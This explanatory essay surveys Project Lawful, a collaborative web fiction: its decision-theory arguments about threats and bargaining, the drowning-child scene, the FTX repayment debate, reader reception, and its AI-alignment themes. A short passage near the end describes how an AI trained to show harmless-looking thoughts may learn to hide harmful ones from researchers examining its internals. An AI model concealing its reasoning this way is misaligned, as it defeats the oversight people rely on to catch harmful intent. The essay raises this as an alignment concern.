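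A reader replied that Keltham's argument assumes the equilibrium dath ilan already has, where nearly everyone refuses and everyone knows it. Suppose the shoes are worth 20 coppers to the robber, and he values the effort and risk of breaking an arm at 5 coppers. If he can't tell his victims apart, threatening people is profitable as long as more than a fifth of them give in. In a city where half of them do, he threatens everyone, and a woman who refuses keeps her shoes but loses the use of her arm. Her refusal makes robbery slightly less profitable, but that mostly benefits other people.

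The children's rule allows a compromise when the victim knows what the other side stands to gain. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose that a crash is worth −100 to each driver, that a driver who makes the other swerve gets 5, and that each would get 2 from a fair agreement to toss a coin over who swerves. If one driver announces that he will never swerve, the other can swerve 97% of the time. She usually avoids a crash, but he averages only 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the fair 2. She needs fairly exact numbers to do this, though. If she swerves 98% of the time, he averages 2.9 and does better than he would under the fair agreement.

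### How the story ends

The story's ending depends on whether Keltham is making a threat. After escaping Cheliax, he decides he would rather destroy all of Creation than let Hell keep torturing people forever. He thinks there are strong arguments that the people he destroyed would wake up somewhere else, as he did after the plane crash, though perhaps somewhere just as unpleasant. He still finds the prospect horrifying.

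Several gods and groups of gods can already destroy the world. They all understand decision theory, so none of them can extort the others by threatening to do it. They make concessions only to someone who would truly prefer destruction to the status quo, and they have ways of checking whether that preference is real. The present order, including Hell, is a compromise that leaves each of these gods preferring the world's survival. Keltham realises that if he gains the same power, they will have to renegotiate that compromise.

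The numbers below are illustrative. The extortionist also wants to close Hell but would hate to see the world end.

| | Hell continues | Hell closes | Creation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keltham | −5 | 10 | 0 |
| Extortionist | 5 | 10 | −100 |
| Typical god | 10 | 7 | 0 |

If the gods refuse Keltham, his best choice is to end Creation, because he values that at 0 and the continuation of Hell at −5. A typical god then gets 0 instead of 7, so it should agree to close Hell. The extortionist does best by leaving the world alone if the gods refuse him, so they keep their 10. They would refuse him even if he had somehow bound himself to carry out his threat, because otherwise anyone could win concessions the same way.

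Keltham therefore has to be careful about altering his own mind. By the time of *the meeting of their minds*, magic has made him and Carissa far more intelligent, and they read each other's thoughts to look for a safer plan. Carissa has just set aside her own grief because it interfered with her work. In Keltham's thoughts she sees that he never tried to dull his pain at the idea of killing everyone. Someone who felt less pain about destroying Creation would do it in a wider range of circumstances, so if he dulled his pain, Pharasma, the goddess whose Creation it is, might conclude that he had altered himself to extort her. He can now put the pain aside for a while, but he keeps it ready to feel again when Pharasma judges his motives.

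He also avoids basing his plan on the chance that the gods will give in, and he limits how Carissa may help him. She wants Hell fixed but doesn't want the world destroyed, so if she shaped the plan too much, the gods could treat it as her threat.

Nethys, the god of knowledge, magic and destruction, has the same problem. He has watched these events in several other versions of Golarion, so he knows what Keltham is going to do. He wants Keltham to succeed because he prefers the new bargain to the old order, but he prefers the old order to destruction. If he caused Keltham's success, the other gods would see Keltham as a weapon Nethys had aimed at them, and would refuse to negotiate. So he limits the damage along the way and nudges Keltham to be friendlier in the final talks. He never removes an obstacle until Keltham has shown he can overcome it alone.

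In the end, Keltham uses an artifact, the starstone, to become a minor god. He uses physics that nobody else in Golarion knows to build weapons that can destroy the world, and tells the gods he will destroy it unless they reach an agreement. They agree to shut down Hell, to stop holding back mortal technology, and to make a few changes that require little of the gods and improve ordinary people's lives. Keltham then puts himself into a long sleep, hoping the future will feel less alien to him.

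This is a consistent account of why the gods yield, but it relies on their ability to check what Keltham really wants and on a world that suits the theory. A human negotiator usually can't tell a sincere Keltham from an extortionist who claims the same preferences. The argument also doesn't settle how much Keltham should get. In the table, each side would accept any reform of Hell that it valued even slightly above 0, and choosing among the reforms acceptable to both is another ultimatum game.

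### Telling a threat from a deterrent

In the story, a threat is a commitment to do something you wouldn't otherwise prefer, which you make because you expect the other side to give in. In July 2026, LessWrong readers discussed an awkward consequence of this definition. A responder who says she will refuse anything under $5 would rather have $2 than nothing, but she commits to refusing because she expects it to improve the offer. Her commitment is therefore a threat, and a proposer who never gives in to threats should ignore it. Keltham's advice to responders thus seems to conflict with his advice to everyone else.

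Some readers answer that it is a threat only if she demands more than her fair share. This is probably the best reply, but it makes the meaning of "threat" depend on what is fair, which the payoffs alone can't determine. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing apples, and Bob says each apple is worth 2 units of utility to him and only 1 to her. Doubling all of Bob's utilities changes none of his choices, so his numbers don't show that he values apples more than Alice does. If he says he is hungrier, they still have to settle what hunger entitles him to.

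Another reply is to ask what each side would do if it had no hope of influencing the other. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments wants the money from selling it, so it isn't making a threat. Prison is harder to classify. Locking up a thief protects people from him, but much of the purpose of prison is to deter others, and a society of people who all ignored threats would have to give up that deterrence, which most of us would want to keep.

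The fair division also depends on what we compare the outcome with. Suppose a highwayman tells a silk merchant that he will burn all her silk unless she gives him half. If we treat him as someone whose consent she needs to keep any silk, the Shapley value awards him half, and after three such meetings she has an eighth of her silk left. If we instead compare the outcome with what she would have had without him there, he has contributed nothing and should get nothing. A man who protected her from other robbers would have a claim to payment.

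Functional decision theory doesn't remove the difficulty. A target can decide never to respond to threats, so that nobody bothers to make them, but a threatener can equally decide to carry out his threats whatever the target's policy is, so that targets learn to give in. If each expects the other to adapt, both end up worse off. Yudkowsky has reportedly said that deriving the right outcomes from a formal version of the theory is an open problem.

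Some of the most promising work looks for a fair division that doesn't reward threats. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor finds that one method, the CoCo value, rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If you acquire a weapon you have no wish to use, and your opponent would pay $1,000 to keep you from using it, the method awards you $500. Diffractor suggests comparing any deal with what both sides would actually choose if talks failed, but there are often many such outcomes, and it isn't clear which to use. A commenter added that this gives people a reason to change their preferences before they bargain, which Keltham fears Pharasma will suspect him of doing.

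Diffractor developed the ROSE value (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) after trying to guess how *Project Lawful* would end. In the simplest case, only Bob can act, and Alice can pay him. Suppose his favourite action gives him $41 and Alice $10, while another gives him $30 and Alice $50. Alice pays him $11.01 to choose the second, leaving him with $41.01 and her with $38.99. If Bob gets a button that destroys Alice's money, the payment stays the same, because pressing the button wouldn't earn him anything. When both can act, the method averages over which of them goes first.

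In that simplest case, a baker with a baked loaf and no other use for it gets one cent for it, so he should agree on a price before he bakes. The method also resists only threats that do the same damage whatever the victim does. If Bob can set things up so that Alice is ruined only if she picks her best option, he still profits, but his profit depends on what he wants for himself, not on how badly he can hurt her.

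## How readers use Keltham, and whether he speaks for Yudkowsky

Diffractor built a theory of bargaining partly by trying to guess how the story would end. Other readers use Keltham in arguments about how much people owe one another. Many of these arguments trace back to a childhood scene that Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong on 24 October 2021 as *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child*. With 336 points and 91 comments, it is listed first among that month's posts on GreaterWrong (2021), another website for reading LessWrong.

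### The child in the pond

A Watcher asks Keltham's class to imagine an adult wearing new clothes that took dozens of hours of the adult's own work. A child has fallen into a muddy pond and seems to be drowning. The pond is shallow enough for the adult to stand in, but the mud would ruin the clothes. The Watcher asks whether it is right to save the child anyway. Every other pupil signals yes. Keltham closes his hand into a fist, which means neither yes nor no. When the Watcher asks him to explain, he says the adult could take fifteen seconds to undress first.

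His classmates argue that if nobody can get the body to help in time, the child will lose the hope of revival that Civilization gives nearly everyone. Keltham agrees that in this case the adult should jump straight in and bill the parents' insurance for the clothes. When some of the others wonder why anyone wouldn't just do that, the Watcher changes the problem so that criminals stage so many near-drownings that insurers and parents refuse to pay. Keltham goes back to saying the adult should undress first, unless the child is about to go under. He says that if society dislikes that, it should deal with the criminals.

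He allows a possible exception where the child might die for good. He suspects that decision theory favours jumping in, because everyone would be richer if people gave up small amounts to save others from huge, unpredictable losses. To use invented numbers, suppose the clothes take 50 hours of work to replace, a life is worth 100,000 hours, and the delay raises the chance of death by one percentage point. If the adult jumps in, the adult loses 50 hours and the child gains the equivalent of 1,000, so anyone who doesn't know which of the two they will be should want adults to jump.

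With these figures, undressing makes sense only if it adds less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of death. An adult who counted a stranger's life at a tenth of its value could accept a 1 in 200 chance. A LessWrong reader objected that even a 1% chance that the delay would be fatal is a reason to go in at once. Keltham never tries to estimate that chance, though he later teaches other people to estimate things.

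The Watcher nevertheless takes Keltham's side, saying that his choice is valid given what he wants and that the others were wrong to treat it as a mistake. None of them had thought about undressing or insurance, because they were too busy showing how moral they were. The Watcher says that most people have selfish and unselfish parts, and that it is dangerous to think you become more virtuous the more the unselfish part crushes the selfish part. The parable encourages this belief by making it seem shameful to care about the clothes. With a little more thought, the children could have found a way to save the child that also gave their selfish side something.

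The Watcher doesn't think these parts work like a utility function. An agent that values an apple 1% more than an orange and chooses between them a million times will take a million apples. Most people can't live like that, with one side of them winning every time. So the Watcher praises Keltham for being coherent but tells his classmates that they are made differently.

One reader asked how anyone could follow this advice without crushing the part that does the crushing. Another answered that you can reform that part without silencing it. It is harder to say which part should give way when parts conflict, since a person made of several parts may have no overall goal to settle the conflict. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he worried about people imagining the parts of a mind as little people, and had tried to edit out anything that suggested this.

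### What Singer wanted the pond to show

Neri's *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, a review of a 2025 book about the parable, traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 paper "Famine, Affluence and Morality". Singer argues that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Nearly everyone agrees that a child matters more than clothes. Singer also argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people who spend money on luxuries while others starve are in much the same position as someone who walks past the pond.

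Keltham's answer does little to rebut this argument. One reader pointed out that Singer is comparing the moral worth of a luxury with that of a life, regardless of what the bystander wants. Singer could accept undressing first if the extra risk were small enough. The fifteen seconds also let Keltham save both the child and the clothes, an option that someone deciding whether to donate to famine relief usually doesn't have.

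Another reader thought the Watcher had the psychology backwards. Far more people do almost nothing for strangers than do almost nothing for themselves, so altruism seems to be what people more often suppress. The reader worried that the scene would give them one more excuse to suppress it.

The scene's defenders mostly had a narrower audience in mind. One LessWrong reader valued the reminder that it is okay to look after yourself, especially among people devoted to effective altruism or AI alignment. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and some of them wear themselves out.

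Even in that audience, many experience altruism as part of who they are. acotra's *The missing mood about EA guilt* describes people who have felt since childhood that they must save drowning strangers. They would find casually dropping that standard more "self-violating" than constantly falling short of it. The Watcher doesn't ask anyone to drop that standard. The lesson is good advice for someone close to burning out, but a weak reply to Singer.

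### From the pond to FTX

Yudkowsky wrote about the pond again a year later, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had given money to many people in effective altruism, and some of them wondered whether they should pay it back. On 12 November Yudkowsky told them on the Effective Altruism Forum that they didn't owe anyone money for work they had already done. He argued that the electricity company wouldn't refund FTX's bills, and neither would a plumber who had worked on its building. Miami had sold FTX the right to name a sports arena for $135 million, and he thought there was a better case for returning that money. He said people who could no longer do the promised work might return some of their funding, but should keep enough to cover a month of looking for another job.

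Yudkowsky called one argument for repayment completely valid. If someone at FTX had cheated its customers to give more to charity, letting charities keep the money might encourage others to do the same. But he would leave repayment to people who could afford it, perhaps the next billionaire in the movement.

Near the end, Yudkowsky brings up the pond. He worries that, in some people, feeling that they ought to ruin the suit, when fifteen seconds would save it, is linked to feeling that they ought to rob a bank to save some children. In both cases they override something meant to hold them back. He says he is much less sure of this part, and he offers no evidence for it. His main argument doesn't depend on it, though neither argument settles whether a bankruptcy court could demand the money.

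Other people have since linked to the scene in discussions of burnout, motivation, eating meat and coordination. The links listed under *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child* include three from autumn 2025 and one from 21 July 2026. Three of those four are comments, and two of the comments have only 2 points each, so by then people were mostly mentioning the scene in passing.

### Turning the story into essays

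Most of the story's other ideas have no such excerpt. In *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences*, Kwa (April 2022) suggested that LessWrong users write them up as essays. The Sequences are the long series of essays on reasoning that made Yudkowsky well known on the site. Kwa thought Yudkowsky probably couldn't write more of them, because he had chronic fatigue syndrome and was tired of bad comments, but that writing glowfic didn't drain him. His new ideas were therefore going into a story that already took far more than a hundred hours to read.

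Kwa's list of possible topics included Keltham's habit of explaining whatever he observes as an equilibrium between rational actors, and whether this works in real life. It also included the idea that people should put off forming a hypothesis as long as they can, because having one biases later thinking in its favour.

Kwa offered $300 to anyone whose attempt received 100 points that year, a fairly high bar, since the proposal itself has 88. Kwa later left the offer open but was no longer excited about it, because there wasn't much evidence that glowfic made people more rational, Yudkowsky had started speaking in public again, and alignment research was getting better and less strange. A user named Max H had written one post that built on the story's treatment of corrigibility and another, loosely inspired by the story, about decision theory, but thought neither qualified. Nobody in the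 discussion reported collecting the money.

The blogger L Rudolf L published a book review in December 2024. It was the closest thing to what Kwa wanted, though the proposal had advised against writing a book review. LessWrong's moderators emailed it to about 30,000 people, and one of them called it by far the best explanation of what the story is like. *Voting results for the 2024 review* highlights Rudolf's later review of his own post as particularly interesting.

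LessWrong's users vote each year on the best posts from an earlier year. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* ranks the drowning-child scene 34th of 149, and *Prizes for the 2021 Review* includes it among the posts that won $100. The story as a whole was harder to judge, because the only thing to vote on was Yudkowsky's announcement that it had passed a million words.

One reviewer gave the announcement −1, writing that the story had been influential but that the announcement contained none of its ideas, and that finding good passages would take a lot of work. A $10,000 bounty for a similar job, compiling the economist Robin Hanson's writings, had gone unclaimed for more than two years. The reviewer had read perhaps 15% of the story and kept wanting to read textbooks instead.

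Another gave it +9, the highest possible vote. Reading most of the first book had taught this person to ask how an unfamiliar civilization works and how to improve it, though they would have done many things differently from Keltham, such as setting up prediction markets before building roads. They disliked that every conversation required suspicion of everyone's motives. They weren't sure how to include the story in a collection and suggested printing a few pages with a link to the rest.

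*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists the announcement in 51st place, just outside the top 50 that LessWrong featured. Diffractor's post on the ROSE value came 21st.

### A very long book

An entry in the *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* has headings that call the story a D&D game, a remake of *The Truman Show* and a maths textbook. Readers who like one of these don't necessarily want the others, and the story covers each at length.

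The most detailed complaint comes from a podcaster who had spent sixteen months discussing another web novel, 1.6 million words long, but gave up on this one after 200,000. The podcaster objected to the pace rather than the mathematics. In the length of two novels, the podcaster wrote, the story had got through one major plot point and set up the next, which would normally take about 25,000 words. The podcaster blamed the format, which authors enjoy because it makes writing so easy, but which gives readers too little for each word.

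Some readers who finished Project Lawful still thought it could be cut to a third of its length. Razied, commenting on Kwa's proposal, couldn't get through the first page because the dense terminology made people sound stilted. But another reader spent about three hours a day on the story for a month and a half and wouldn't have wanted it shorter, except for a couple of side chapters. Someone else wondered whether fans would agree on which parts they liked less. If they don't, a shorter edition would be hard to produce.

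Rudolf finds Keltham annoying and endearing by turns. Keltham talks too much, and often stops to complain that the local language needs so many syllables for a phrase like "coordination failure". He also attacks every problem with great energy, from chemistry to the chance that his hosts are lying to him. Rudolf thinks Carissa is a much better character and praises the story for making even its villains good at their jobs.

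A commenter replied that readers mostly see Cheliax on its best behaviour. Its rulers need Keltham's help and can't force him to give it, so they have to run his project sensibly. The project falls apart almost as soon as he and Carissa leave, because the remaining overseers care more about cruelty and obedience than about results.

### Does Keltham speak for Yudkowsky?

Rudolf's review is the main case for reading the story as Yudkowsky's own philosophy. He calls the story the most explicit statement of that philosophy. In lecture after lecture, he saw a kind of argument in which a few common-sense requirements leave only one mathematical answer "spotlighted". The older essays had not made clear to him how central this kind of argument was. Yudkowsky makes the same case about coherence under his own name. Before checking who had written the FTX post, one reader thought its writer spoke "fluent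 LessWrong" and wondered whether they had read *Project Lawful*.

But Keltham is a teenager whose hosts are lying to him, and he is often wrong. The narrator corrects his forecast about his own life, and Korva lists the mistakes he made in Cheliax. He makes his argument about shoes and broken arms when he is confused about why teachers punish students. Dweomite, another commenter on Kwa's proposal, pointed out that these punishments reinforce behaviour and aren't really threats, so the argument doesn't apply. Dweomite at first took the speech for the mistake of someone who had never lived outside dath ilan, but after reading much further decided that refusing threats was a considered philosophical position and important to the plot.

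In the same discussion, Slider argued that the authors can't agree with everything in the story, because the characters believe such different things, and that nobody should conclude from it that Evil is a supreme virtue. Said Achmiz thought that many of the lessons the story seemed meant to teach were wrong. Achmiz found the narrator's arguments no more convincing than Keltham's, so Keltham's youth doesn't answer the complaint.

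Readers sometimes can't tell how serious a passage is. In one thread, the story suggests that the past must have had a beginning. One reader called this technobabble, meant mainly to sound like advanced knowledge. Another had asked Yudkowsky about it and reported that Yudkowsky defended it mathematically.

The safest way to tell whether Keltham speaks for Yudkowsky is to check whether Yudkowsky says the same thing outside the story. He largely does about coherence and threats, but he doesn't share Keltham's guesses about Cheliax or plan for 144 children. They partly agree about selfishness. In the FTX post, Yudkowsky praises people who do the job they promised, take the pay and spend it on making themselves happy, which is close to how Keltham sees honest trade. He then says he wishes he had more of that spirit and feels "a bit of a hypocrite" for recommending it. He seems to partly admire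 Keltham's selfishness without quite sharing it.

Rudolf considers Yudkowsky the most important philosopher of the century so far because he has joined so many ideas into one system, although little of the mathematics is original. But Rudolf doesn't think the system is rigorous enough for its predictions, including those about AI, to count as those of a tested scientific theory. In a later review of his own post, he compared the system to a theory in macroeconomics, which sometimes gives coherent predictions but can't be worked through mechanically like one in physics. He expects later thinkers to find much of it right but also to correct it.

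### Learning from a story, and a story about AI

Several readers say the story changed how they think. One credits it, along with Lintamande's other glowfic, with a much deeper understanding of honesty, honour and trustworthiness, and of why someone might follow a moral rule. But this reader had read so much glowfic that it was hard to tell how much *Project Lawful* contributed. Such reports also come mainly from people who enjoyed the story enough to keep reading.

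Slider thought the lessons would be hard to shorten because characters use an idea just before or after someone explains it, and seeing it in use is part of learning it. How much readers learn also depends on how they read. Kwa had read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's earlier teaching novel, quickly, like any other book. Friends who got more out of it had read carefully, sometimes stopping after a chapter to predict what would happen next.

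Some readers think the most important lessons are about AI and come mostly from the plot and from characters other than Keltham. In Golarion the gods are superintelligent, but they can send humans only short and unclear messages. Their followers have to work out what a brief instruction means after circumstances have changed. Rudolf describes this as the alignment problem in reverse, since the weaker party is trying to let a much more intelligent one steer it. Aspexia Rugatonn, who leads the church of Asmodeus in Cheliax, is often annoyed that others can't do this well. She becomes emotional only once, when someone finally explains corrigibility as well as she could.

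Mind-reading in Cheliax also suggests a parallel with AI research. Researchers try to understand an AI system by examining what happens inside it. If they also train the system to have harmless-looking thoughts, it may learn to hide the harmful ones, which would make examining its thoughts less informative. Students in Cheliax likewise learn not to finish heretical thoughts, so a mind-reader finds nothing wrong.

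Rudolf agreed that fiction communicates a worldview well, but pointed out that authors tend to write worlds in which their own theories work. He described the gods of Golarion as "quite fine-tuned" to make functional decision theory and corrigibility important. A critic elsewhere on LessWrong objected to Yudkowsky citing a utopia full of geniuses who agree with him, since an invented world can differ from ours in almost any way.

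This problem affects some of the lessons more than others. Punishing people for their visible thoughts teaches them to hide those thoughts whether or not magic exists, and one can make the argument about AI training without mentioning Cheliax. Keltham's bargain with the gods depends much more on the setting.
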